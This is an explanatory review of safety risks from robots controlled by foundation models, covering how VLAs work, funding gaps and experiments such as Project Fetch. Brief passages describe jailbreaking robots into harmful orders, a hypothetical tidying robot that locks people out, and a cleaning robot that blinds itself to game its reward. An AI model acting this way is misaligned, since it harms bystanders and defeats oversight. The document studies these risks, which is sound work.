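# Attention to the risks of AI-controlled robots in alignment research and developer safety frameworks

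## Robots controlled by foundation models and the harms they can do

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world, acts on it through a machine and senses the result. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, warehouse arms with cameras and the humanoid robots that several companies want to put in homes. Many companies use the term "physical AI" for much the same thing. In the past few years, developers have begun using foundation models to control robots, either partly or entirely. These are large models trained on broad data, of the kind that also power chatbots. A robot controlled this way can take an instruction in plain language, look at a room that was not in its training data and produce movements that no engineer programmed in advance.

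This change makes alignment research and frontier safety frameworks, which both developed around language models, relevant to robots. Alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for checking its models for dangerous capabilities and deciding how to respond. How much attention robots get in either depends on what counts as a robot risk, which is hard to decide without knowing how the robots work.

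### The robot pipeline and where a foundation model fits

Engineers traditionally build a robot's software as a pipeline. A perception stage turns camera images and other sensor readings into objects and positions. A planning stage works out a sequence of steps or a path through space. A control stage converts the path into motor commands many times a second, using position readings from the joints to correct errors. Because each stage is designed for a known task, such as welding, the robot is predictable but can do little else.

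*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a foundation model can now be used at any of the three stages. In perception, it recognises objects that no one listed in advance. In planning, it turns an instruction into a sequence of ready-made skills. For example, a language model given the skills "move to" and "grab" can turn "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a list of skill calls, while conventional controllers still control the robot's movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, goes furthest by combining all three stages in one network, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands directly.

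The arrangement matters for safety because a language-model planner produces a plan in words, which a person or a second program can read before the robot moves. An end-to-end VLA can turn an image into movement without producing anything readable in between.

### How developers make a VLA

Developers start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. It has learned from web data what a napkin looks like and where people put used ones. But a system may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate its weight or notice that it has begun to slip. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) treats this distinction between knowledge and skill as fundamental to the field.

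The model learns the missing skill by imitating recordings of robots that people control. An operator steers a robot through a task remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's actions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the term "vision-language-action model", used demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each recording was labelled with a verb and one or more nouns that described what the robot was doing.

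The model also needs a way to express movement. A language model writes by choosing tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary, one after another, and RT-2 outputs movements in the same way, as action tokens. Brohan and colleagues divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and assigned a token to each step. An action is then a string of eight numbers: one indicates whether the task is over, three give the gripper's change in position, three give its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens.

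The researchers trained RT-2 on robot recordings and web data together because this gave better results in unfamiliar situations than robot data alone. Using knowledge from the web data, RT-2 could choose a rock when asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, but its physical skills were limited to those in the robot recordings. When a prompt called for a movement, the researchers restricted the model's output to valid action tokens so that the motors would not receive invalid commands. Under this restriction, the model also cannot decline an order in words.

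Action tokens are slow. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and issued between one and three commands a second. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took another route at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They kept a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters and attached a separate module of 300 million, the "action expert", which produces continuous movements instead of tokens. It works by flow matching, a relative of the method behind many image generators. In training, the researchers take a demonstrated stretch of movement *A*, blend it with random noise *ε* to get

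*A*(τ) = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*,

and train the network to predict the direction that leads from the noise back to the demonstration. In use, the module starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten small steps along the predicted direction *v*:

*A*(τ + 0.1) = *A*(τ) + 0.1 · *v*.

The prediction *v* depends on the camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles. At τ = 1 the noise has become a "chunk" of 50 future actions, which the robot can carry out at up to 50 a second.

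Black and colleagues trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own recordings from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, and then refined it on smaller, cleaner sets of 5 to 100 or more hours per task. They used the messier data first because a model trained only on flawless demonstrations never learns to recover from a mistake.

Later VLAs have largely followed the second route, according to the review of earlier work in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). Many also use two models, one that reasons slowly about the task and another that generates movements quickly. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) describes this pattern in several recent systems.

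### One instruction, from camera to movement

Black and colleagues gave their robots tasks such as "clear the table". A higher-level vision-language model looks at the table and breaks the task into subtasks, such as "pick up the napkin" and then "throw the napkin into the trash". The VLA receives the current subtask, two or three camera images and the joint angles. It converts the images into the same kind of numerical representation as the words, and the action expert generates the next 50 actions, which take one second at full speed. The motors carry out the commands, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats until the napkin is in the bin and the higher-level model issues the next subtask. The longer tasks of this kind took the robots between 5 and 20 minutes.

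In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, one model likewise plans the steps and passes the movement to a VLA, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. The VLA now moves the robot's whole body. Herald Business' *Google launches Gemini Robotics 2, enabling robots to tie trash bags* reports that a humanoid told to put an object in the green box on the lower shelf can walk over, pick the object up, bend down and place it. In the company's own tests, Innovation Post noted, a humanoid succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 68.4% at picking objects off a table. Within four months, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a successor that Google DeepMind calls its most capable VLA.

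This loop concerns only how to do the task. The robot adjusts its movements for someone still drinking from the glass on the table, or for a toddler holding the tablecloth, only to the extent that the model happened to learn to do so from the demonstrations or web data.

### Three senses of "safe"

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds, and most disagreements about whether robots are safe turn out to concern different ones.

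Action safety means keeping the robot's movements within physical limits, so that it does not collide with anything, force a joint past its range, or use excessive force on a person. Roboticists have worked on this for decades, and Kim and colleagues regard the requirements as relatively well understood, but the problem is not solved. The standard methods need an accurate model of how the robot moves and a predefined set of unsafe states, and both are hard to obtain in a cluttered kitchen.

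Decision safety, which Google DeepMind calls "semantic safety", concerns whether an action is right in its context. A robot that sets a soft toy on a hot stove may move slowly and gently and touch no one, but the toy could still catch fire. Decision safety became a practical problem when robots began to take open-ended instructions, since a robot that only welds has few chances to misjudge a situation.

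Human-centred safety concerns whether, over time, the people around a robot find it predictable and trust it about as much as it deserves. A robot can pass the other two tests and still startle people or lead them to rely on it too much.

A safeguard against one kind of failure does little to prevent the others. A filter that limits force would not stop a robot from carefully handing a knife to a small child. A language model might classify the handover as unsafe, but it cannot react fast enough to stop an arm about to hit someone. In a position paper, Kim and colleagues argue that robots need separate safety layers outside the main model, one to screen plans and one to screen movements. They do not show that this design works, but relying on a single safeguard would leave some failures unaddressed either way.

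Current VLAs appear to have little decision safety by default. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested VLAs on scenes in which a person could come to harm and the safe output was to stay still. The hazards included hands in the way, fire, electricity, water and falls. π0 moved in every case, and OpenVLA, a widely used open model, had the lowest rate in the comparison, at 95.67%. A sample counted as unsafe if any of six movement values passed a very small threshold at any moment, so a slight drift counted the same as a lunge. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would injure anyone. They do indicate that the models had not learned to stay still in dangerous scenes, which is unsurprising in systems trained to imitate people completing tasks. Safety training on the paper's new data cut one model's rate from 98.92% to 9.67%, which suggests that the problem persisted at least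 partly because developers had not tried to fix it.

### A wider taxonomy of harms

Discussions of the risks of robots cover more than injury. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest classification, sorting the harms into four groups and explaining what a physical body adds to the general problems of AI in each.

| Group | Risks within it | What a body adds |
|---|---|---|
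| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidental harm | The system can injure people directly |
| Informational | Privacy violations; misinformation | Cameras and microphones move through private spaces, and people may trust a helper in the house |
| Economic | Loss of jobs; inequality; concentration of power | Machines replace physical labour as well as mental work |
| Social | Bias; unclear liability; lack of transparency; unhealthy attachment; upheaval in how people live | Bias can end in an injury, and a human-like presence can deepen dependence |

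Perlo and colleagues also compared these risks with existing rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They found that rules on physical and informational harms were the most developed, mainly in laws on vehicles, drones, machinery and data, and that very few rules covered economic and social harms.

The taxonomy suits policymakers who want a comprehensive list of harms, but it has drawbacks as a measuring tool. It mixes harms caused by robots failing with those that would result from robots working extremely well, such as mass unemployment. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many entries extend risks chatbots already pose, and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term meant to distinguish recent products from traditional robotics. The entry for accidental harm also combines hardware faults, misunderstood situations and misaligned goals, although different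 specialists work on each.

### Four cases at the boundary

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at a tournament in Moscow. The Associated Press reported in *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) that video showed the arm taking one of the boy's pieces and then seizing his finger as he tried to make a move. Four adults struggled to free him. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said that the rented robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident. IoT World Today reported in *Chess Robot Breaks Child’s Finger* that the boy had apparently moved before the machine was ready. This was a failure of action safety. A limit on grip force, or a sensor for hands over the board, could have prevented it regardless of which software chose the moves. A generous definition of embodied AI would include the arm,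 because it acted on the world and responded to its opponent. But the accident happened a year before RT-2 and did not require a foundation model. Perlo and colleagues would more naturally class the arm with classical robots, which lack the autonomy and reasoning they associate with embodied AI.

A robot that obeys a harmful order is a much clearer case, and it counts as an embodied AI risk on any reasonable definition. Someone might tell a household robot to block a fire exit, or wrap the order in a story that gets it past the model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that commercial robots inherit this weakness from the language models inside them, and they list deliberate collisions with people among the possible results. Every movement could stay within the robot's force limits, because the failure lies in the decision to obey, which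 the robot then physically carries out.

A robot could also do harm without being given a harmful order. For example, a robot trained to keep a room tidy might start locking people out because empty rooms stay tidy. It would be pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, even though no part had broken and no attacker was involved. Unintended goals are the central worry of alignment research and the starting point for arguments about large-scale catastrophe involving robots. They count as an embodied AI risk too, but it is harder to decide which work on them counts as attention to robots, because the unwanted goal arises in the model. A researcher who studies unwanted goals in a chatbot may be working on the same fault without mentioning robots. Whether that work counts depends on whether its results carry over to a model trained to control a robot.

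A chatbot that persuades a person to do the damage falls outside embodied AI, even though the injury may be as physical as the boy's broken finger. The definition in *Physical AI* requires a system to intervene through a physical interface, by driving motors or commanding equipment, and to use feedback from the result. A persuaded person is not equipment, and can refuse, hesitate or call the police. The line is a little uncomfortable, since the same model with the same aim would cross it if its owner connected it to a robot arm. It is still worth drawing because the defences differ, and a force limit, for example, can be set on a robot arm but not on a conversation.

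These choices largely determine how much attention any measure will find. Counting accidents like the one in Moscow brings in decades of work on collision avoidance and the international standards for industrial robots, which makes robot safety look like a mature field. Counting the persuasive chatbot adds a large share of all safety research on language models, and counting every entry in the taxonomy of Perlo and colleagues adds labour economics and privacy law. Most of this literature drops out if the count includes only harms that depend on a foundation model's decision and reach the world through a machine, which covers the harmful order and the unintended goal. This narrow count is the better test of neglect because it isolates harms that older robot engineering was not designed to handle and that chatbot research addresses only if its results transfer. However, it will understate how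 much general alignment work may help with robots.

Search terms cause a smaller distortion of the same kind. Researchers use "embodied AI" for software agents that navigate simulated houses, and *Physical AI* extends the term "physical AI" to adaptive traffic signals and the magnetic control of plasma in a fusion experiment. A keyword count of either phrase will therefore include a lot of work that doesn't involve physical robots.

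## How much alignment research concerns robots

The attention a field gives to a risk can be estimated from how many papers it publishes on the subject, how much money it spends, how many people do the work, and how often the subject appears in reviews, research agendas and funding calls, though none of these measures is reliable alone.

Papers are the easiest to count, but a count gives a four-page workshop paper the same weight as a three-year project and misses work that companies don't publish. Spending is a better guide to priorities if someone tracks it separately. A general alignment grant can pay for work on robots, and a robot maker can pay for safety work out of its product budget, without either sum being recorded as "robot safety". Head counts are hard to make because some researchers divide their time. The topics in research agendas show what reviewers and funders believe the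 field includes, which may lag behind current research or leave out people from another discipline.

### From the cleaning robot to the chatbot

Robots were once the standard example in alignment writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, an early and influential list of practical research problems, used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or disable its own vision if its reward depended on finding no mess. It would have to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, even though its owner could not check every decision. It should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in a power socket, and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

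Theorists used robots too. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is unsure of *u*, the value of its planned action to that person. Acting at once is worth E[*u*], and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also wait for the person, who allows the action only if *u* is positive. Waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is at least as much as either alternative. A robot that is unsure of *u* and can rely on the person's judgement therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

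In both works, the robot stands for any system that pursues an objective. Its body makes its mistakes easy to picture, but neither work depends on the robot having one. Early alignment research was therefore less about robots than a search for the word "robot" would suggest.

Researchers then applied these methods to text. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI used the same kind of comparison to train language models, and this method became a standard step in making chatbots. Researchers could also use language models to test concerns that had been hypothetical.

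The change is visible in research on "assistance games", which grew out of papers like *The Off-Switch Game*. Assistance games are formal models of a machine that must learn what a person wants while helping them. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists five outputs for this agenda. The first concerns agents built from language models, and none mentions a robot in its title.

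### A count of titles in one field review

Arb's survey sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. Excluding evaluations, it lists more than 500 titles, some more than once. No title or agenda name in that part of the survey contains "robot", "embodied" or "vision-language-action".

This count is based on titles, so it would miss a paper that uses a robot but doesn't name one in its title. The web edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), has a large section on evaluations, which test what models can do or tend to do. The first five categories in that section cover general intelligence, specific capabilities, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction and self-awareness, and together they contain 69 papers. The category descriptions don't mention physical machines, though one of the categories could still include a robot benchmark.

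The count of zero is partly a result of how the team compiled the survey. According to the *Methodology* page, the team gathered preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, then added the papers of about 120 safety researchers, posts from two discussion forums and several smaller lists. This search could easily miss a robotics paper about "safe control". The team also excluded work on misuse, policy, legislation and standards, which rules out papers on jailbreaking robots (misuse) and the taxonomy by Perlo and colleagues (policy). The team cautions on the same page that a paper's omission is not strong evidence against its relevance.

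One paper is a fairer test because it falls within the survey's scope. At the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), the future founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new non-profit, presented what they call the first mechanistic interpretability paper for steering robot foundation models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings, and steering means changing its internal signals to change its behaviour. The paper appeared within the twelve months the survey covers, and the survey has an agenda for its method, "activation engineering", but the 15 papers listed there do not include it. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so a single omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how rarely alignment researchers look at robotics conferences.

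Arb's result of zero applies only to its own survey, not to the other overviews of the field that *Methodology* mentions. These include the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities and the International AI Safety Report, the second of which, for example, covers misuse.

Arb Research's funding notes list Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, as a backer of more than a dozen agendas, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as a backer of five. These agendas range from lie detection to removing dangerous knowledge from models, and none is about robots. The notes use the survey's categories, so a robot grant that fitted none of them would not appear.

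Funding calls can be too general to show how much alignment research concerns robots. AISI's Alignment Project opened as a £15 million fund for alignment work, with grants of up to £1 million, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Its purpose is broad enough that it might pay for research on robots, but its size doesn't show whether it does.

### Work by robotics and security researchers

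The literature is much larger outside the alignment field. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation called Convergent Robotics, write that robotics and machine-learning researchers have produced a comprehensive body of work on the vulnerabilities of physical AI. They cite several surveys, including one by Li and colleagues that examines a robot's software layer by layer. A fault in one layer can spread to every layer after it, so an attacker who fools the cameras may not need to attack the planner. Such broad surveys now catalogue hundreds of results on attacks and defences.

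Research on robot safety can be extensive and still barely address alignment. According to Alt and colleagues, most current research concerns robots that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that someone deliberately misuses, and the harm it considers is a failed task or an immediate injury. Much of the misuse research still fits the narrow definition of embodied AI risk, because it concerns a foundation model's decision to obey harmful orders. Far less research examines robots that develop unintended goals.

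The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper arguing for the new organisation, draws a similar boundary. It credits roboticists with a rich literature on machines with narrow tasks and a clear definition of safety. It finds only "a small number of works in the past year" on robot foundation models, and cites six as examples. Three study the internals of VLAs, one jailbreaks robots that language models control, and two extend methods from control theory to hazards other than collisions. The list omits others, such as *ROBOSHACKLES*.

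Robotics researchers see the same divide. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, reports their view that alignment efforts have "almost entirely focused on chatbots". In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), like Kim and colleagues, call for layered safeguards, and stress that these must take account of context. The paper appeared in *Science Robotics*, which a search focused on alignment forums and preprints could miss.

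### The people who do the work

Arb Research's survey of the field has no separate agenda for robots, so it gives no estimate of how many people work on them. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs. Another 100 to 200 work on reverse-engineering networks, and 20 to 70 on the safety of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

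Judging by author lists, the group working on both alignment and robotics appears to be small. Three of the five people who wrote the taxonomy by Perlo and colleagues (Jared Perlo, Alexander Robey and Fazl Barez) also co-wrote *Beyond alignment*, which has nine authors. Arb's survey lists Barez and Zico Kolter, another of the nine, under the removal of dangerous knowledge from language models. A count by specialism would class both as language-model researchers and miss their work on robots.

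New researchers have an established route into language-model safety through the MATS programme, which pairs them with mentors and has helped hundreds find a research topic and publish. The Physical AI Safety Institute says that physical AI safety has no equivalent. Its claim is about dedicated programmes, and a general fellowship could still accept a project on robots. The institute also has an interest in making the claim, since it is recruiting for its own fellowship.

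Workshops on robot safety have begun to appear. Alt and colleagues helped to organise the first workshop on safe physical AI at IJCAI, a large AI conference, and the Physical AI Safety Institute will hold its own first workshop at CoRL in Austin on 12 November 2026. In the call for papers, Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026* writes of robot foundation models that "almost nobody is working on their safety". The listed speakers include academics from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and Vikas Sindhwani, whom the call describes as the lead for robot safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. "Almost nobody" is too strong if taken literally, since some people do work on the problem, though apparently not many.

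### $18.7 billion against almost nothing

According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models, while dedicated funding for the models' safety, "to our knowledge, rounds to zero". The institute's founders say they know of no ratio so lopsided elsewhere in frontier AI.

The larger number is the total raised by two groups of startups as of mid-2026. Companies focused on robot models had raised about $7.9 billion, including $1.8–2 billion for Skild AI and $1.07 billion for Physical Intelligence, the maker of π0. Companies focused on humanoids had raised about $10.8 billion, including $1.9 billion for Figure and $1.7 billion for NEURA Robotics. The entries for the first group add up to slightly more than its subtotal, so the total is approximate.

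The sum is also a generous measure of spending on robot models, because it counts all the capital these companies have raised to date, and the humanoid makers must spend much of theirs on hardware and factories. It also includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, whose models of three-dimensional space have other uses besides robotics. However, it leaves out what large companies such as Google and Tesla spend on robots from their own budgets.

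The figure of zero is harder to check because no public funding index tracks robot safety as its own category, so companies could be spending money on it without any being recorded there. The institute's own seed grant from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, is a small exception if the claim is read strictly. Google DeepMind presumably also pays its robot safety lead a salary. Any money the startups spend on safety engineering comes out of the $18.7 billion, so the comparison counts it as development.

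Public research grants are a more serious counterexample. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded research through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The name refers to systems in which a learned component makes some of the decisions, which can include self-driving cars and drones. Arb Research mentions the programme in its entry on "guaranteed-safe AI", which seeks mathematical assurance about what a system will do, and also lists the report of an NSF workshop on the science of safe AI there. Such grants are not reserved for robot foundation models, or even for robots, so counting all of them would overstate the funding for robot safety. The word "dedicated" excludes them all, which understates it.

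The ratio depends heavily on these choices. The development figures in the table below come from the Physical AI Safety Institute. The $10 million and the 1% are assumptions used only to illustrate the effect.

| Counted as development | Counted as safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All the startups, $18.7 billion | Grants reserved for robot foundation models, close to zero | Too large to be informative |
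| All except World Labs, $17.5 billion | $10 million of public grants (assumed) | About 1,750 to 1 |
| Startups focused on robot models, $7.9 billion | $10 million of public grants (assumed) | 790 to 1 |
| All the startups, $18.7 billion | 1% of that capital, spent on safety inside the companies (assumed) | 100 to 1 |

Even the lowest of these ratios is steep, but the same arithmetic would make safety look neglected in any branch of AI. The newsletter that announced the £15 million Alignment Project also cited a *Financial Times* report on a "$3 trillion AI building boom" in data centres, chips and power. Comparing the boom with the project gives a ratio of roughly 150,000 to 1. That would be an absurd measure of attention to language-model safety, because it ignores the hundreds of safety researchers whom companies employ. The robot figure also leaves out company researchers, and nobody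 outside the robot companies knows how many they have. The founders' claim that robotics has the most lopsided ratio in frontier AI therefore remains unproven.

The founders are also seeking money for work they describe as underfunded. Their white paper asks readers to donate, and the Physical AI Safety Institute has a fundraising page. Alt and colleagues endorse the founders' case, but they are not independent judges because they are starting an organisation in the same field. These interests are a reason to check the numbers. The white paper's careful wording mostly holds up, since the only grant it names that is reserved for the safety of robot foundation models is the institute's own. Häon's call for papers makes a looser claim, contrasting "$18B+ in funding" with "almost nobody", and omits the qualifications that made the original defensible.

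## Language-model developers that now build for robots

Several language-model developers now also work on robots, though the $18.7 billion total excludes their own spending. They already have safety teams and published frameworks, which a young robot company may lack. How far they can apply those teams and frameworks to a robot depends on what they supply for it, because that largely determines whether they would notice a dangerous use and could stop it.

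### Three kinds of involvement

Developers are most deeply involved when they train a robot model, as Google DeepMind does. They choose the training data and can teach the model to hold still when someone is in the way. The developer's influence after release depends on where the model runs. Figure has so far talked only of selling its robots and software together, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*, which would let it collect logs and update its robots remotely. Two startups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, instead opened waitlists on 13 October 2026 for access to their best models through an application programming interface (API). Typically, the customer's robot sends camera images and sensor readings to the developer's servers and gets back a list of actions, so the developer can inspect each request and cut a customer off.

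Google DeepMind also has a VLA that runs on the robot itself, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents this as a benefit for places without an internet connection, but it also means that requests don't have to pass through the company's servers. Google DeepMind then controls how the model is used mainly by choosing its customers, and it limits its VLAs to early-access partners.

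A developer can instead supply a language model that plans for a robot while another system controls its movements. Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is available to outside developers through Google AI Studio, so it reaches many more people than the VLAs do. The company can see the instructions and images that customers send, and can train the planner to refuse requests. The robot's maker or owner still controls the motors and the emergency stop, and can replace a planner that refuses too often.

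Under general access, the loosest arrangement, a customer pays for a model such as Claude or GPT and connects it to a robot, often by asking it to write the control program. The developer sees text, code and perhaps images, and may not be able to tell whether the robot is real or simulated. It can refuse the request or suspend the account, but a finished program keeps running without the model. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a drone that follows someone around a house using software written with widely available models. Once that software is written, stopping the drone is up to whoever is near it or holds the controls.

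A developer's models can therefore end up directing robots even if the company never decided to enter robotics. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write code for a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions described the dish as fragile.

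### OpenAI's return

OpenAI worked on robots before it released ChatGPT. Its Dactyl project trained a robotic hand in simulation to handle real objects, and in 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube. The company then closed the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the closure to 2020, while InfoCity's *OpenAI планирует сосредоточится на создании гуманоидных роботов* (2025), which relays reporting by Wired, dates it to 2021. According to The Decoder, OpenAI thought that it could reach artificial general intelligence faster without robots and that robot training data was too scarce.

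OpenAI later invested in the robotics companies Figure, 1X and Physical Intelligence. In 2024 it agreed to work with Figure on models for humanoids, but Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced in February 2025 that Figure was withdrawing. By then OpenAI had begun rebuilding its own robotics team, in January 2025 according to The Decoder.

DonanımHaber's *OpenAI sessizce robot eğitimi gerçekleştiriyor*, which relays a Business Insider report from January 2026, describes an OpenAI laboratory in San Francisco that had quadrupled in size within a year. About 100 paid data collectors worked in shifts around the clock, steering inexpensive robot arms through chores such as folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster. A shortage of such data had helped persuade OpenAI to stop its earlier robotics work.

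The laboratory concentrated on robot arms, but in October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company would build a humanoid. He expects "a cool demo in 2027" and no robots walking the streets for a few years after that. Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* found job advertisements for manufacturing and supply-chain staff and for work on custom actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints. According to one advertisement, OpenAI's short-term aim is to build robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure, and its long-term aim is a personal robot. If OpenAI sells such a robot running its own model, it will have more control over dangerous uses than it has when a customer connects GPT to someone else's robot.

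### Google DeepMind and the other entrants

Google DeepMind has no comparable gap between RT-2 in 2023 and its 2026 releases. Parada reports that its on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The model can therefore end up in robots that Google DeepMind never tested.

NVIDIA also trains robot models, including GR00T N1. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, for about $13 billion. Hugging Face also maintains LeRobot, a free robotics library. Users can run and retrain a downloaded model on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor or stop them.

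Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, a startup that trained robot models, in 2024. Meta and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models, set up robotics teams in 2025. Elon Musk leads both Tesla, which has worked on its Optimus humanoid for years, and xAI, which develops the Grok language models. A robot that combined Optimus and Grok would put the planner, the movement model and the hardware under one owner.

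China's most visible entrants are hardware manufacturers. XPENG, a carmaker, recently had its IRON humanoid walk off the production line by itself. In 2024, Unitree released the G1, a cheap humanoid that buyers can modify, and Understanding Robots credits it with a boom in humanoid software research. Artificial Analysis used a virtual G1 in its benchmark, and Anthropic has used Unitree's robot dog in its experiments. An American language model can direct a Chinese robot without the model's developer or the robot's manufacturer arranging it, and both companies may then lack a full view of what the robot is doing.

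### Project Fetch

Anthropic began by measuring how much its language model helped people who were not roboticists. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own skills. Each team had one day in a warehouse to make its four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

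The teams first steered the dog with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. In the last phase, they had to program the dog to find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog. The team without Claude discarded the easiest method because of a false claim it had found online. It still had no connection at lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. The team without Claude wrote a steering program faster, but the Claude team's program was easier to use because it streamed live video. By evening,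 the Claude team's dog could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back.

The developer's experiment also had a near miss. The Claude team told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone. Claude had written much of the control program, but the error was the team's own arithmetic. No check in the software stopped the dog, so preventing a collision depended on a person being close enough to grab it.

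Anthropic concluded that Claude had given non-experts substantial help, and that models can often soon do alone what they first help people do. It also warned that models' skill with robots and other hardware might improve abruptly. The trial compared only two teams, so it can't measure the help reliably. A difference between the people, or one misleading web page, could account for much of the gap. All eight participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it. The hint, however, narrowed the gap.

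### The same tasks without a human team

Before the 2025 trial, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot dog. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in three trials with the newer Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task.

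| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Three trials with one type of robot are too few to measure the speed-up precisely, but a nineteenfold difference from the faster team is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could place the robot dog behind the ball but could not adjust its pushes well enough when the ball rolled off course. People had learned to do this by hand with some practice. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved the harder problem of controlling the robot's joints.

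They attribute the improvement to general progress in the models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to teach Claude robotics. A safety team that reviewed only robot products would have missed the improvement.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder kinds of control, mostly in simulation. When language models chose each movement of a robot arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. None got a fallen humanoid to stand up. Real-time control of a legged robot would need about 83 decisions a second, and the models managed fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation between decisions.

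The models did much better when they supervised a VLA and could accept, change or replace its proposed movements. On familiar tasks, every model still did worse than the VLA alone, because the models sometimes overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA failed, some models occasionally succeeded. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a language model in isolation will understate what it can do with a competent controller.

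Their trials with a real robot dog also produced two accidents or near accidents. Claude Opus 4.6 classed a small bin as out of the way, then walked the dog into it, and the dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door. People stopped the dog both times.

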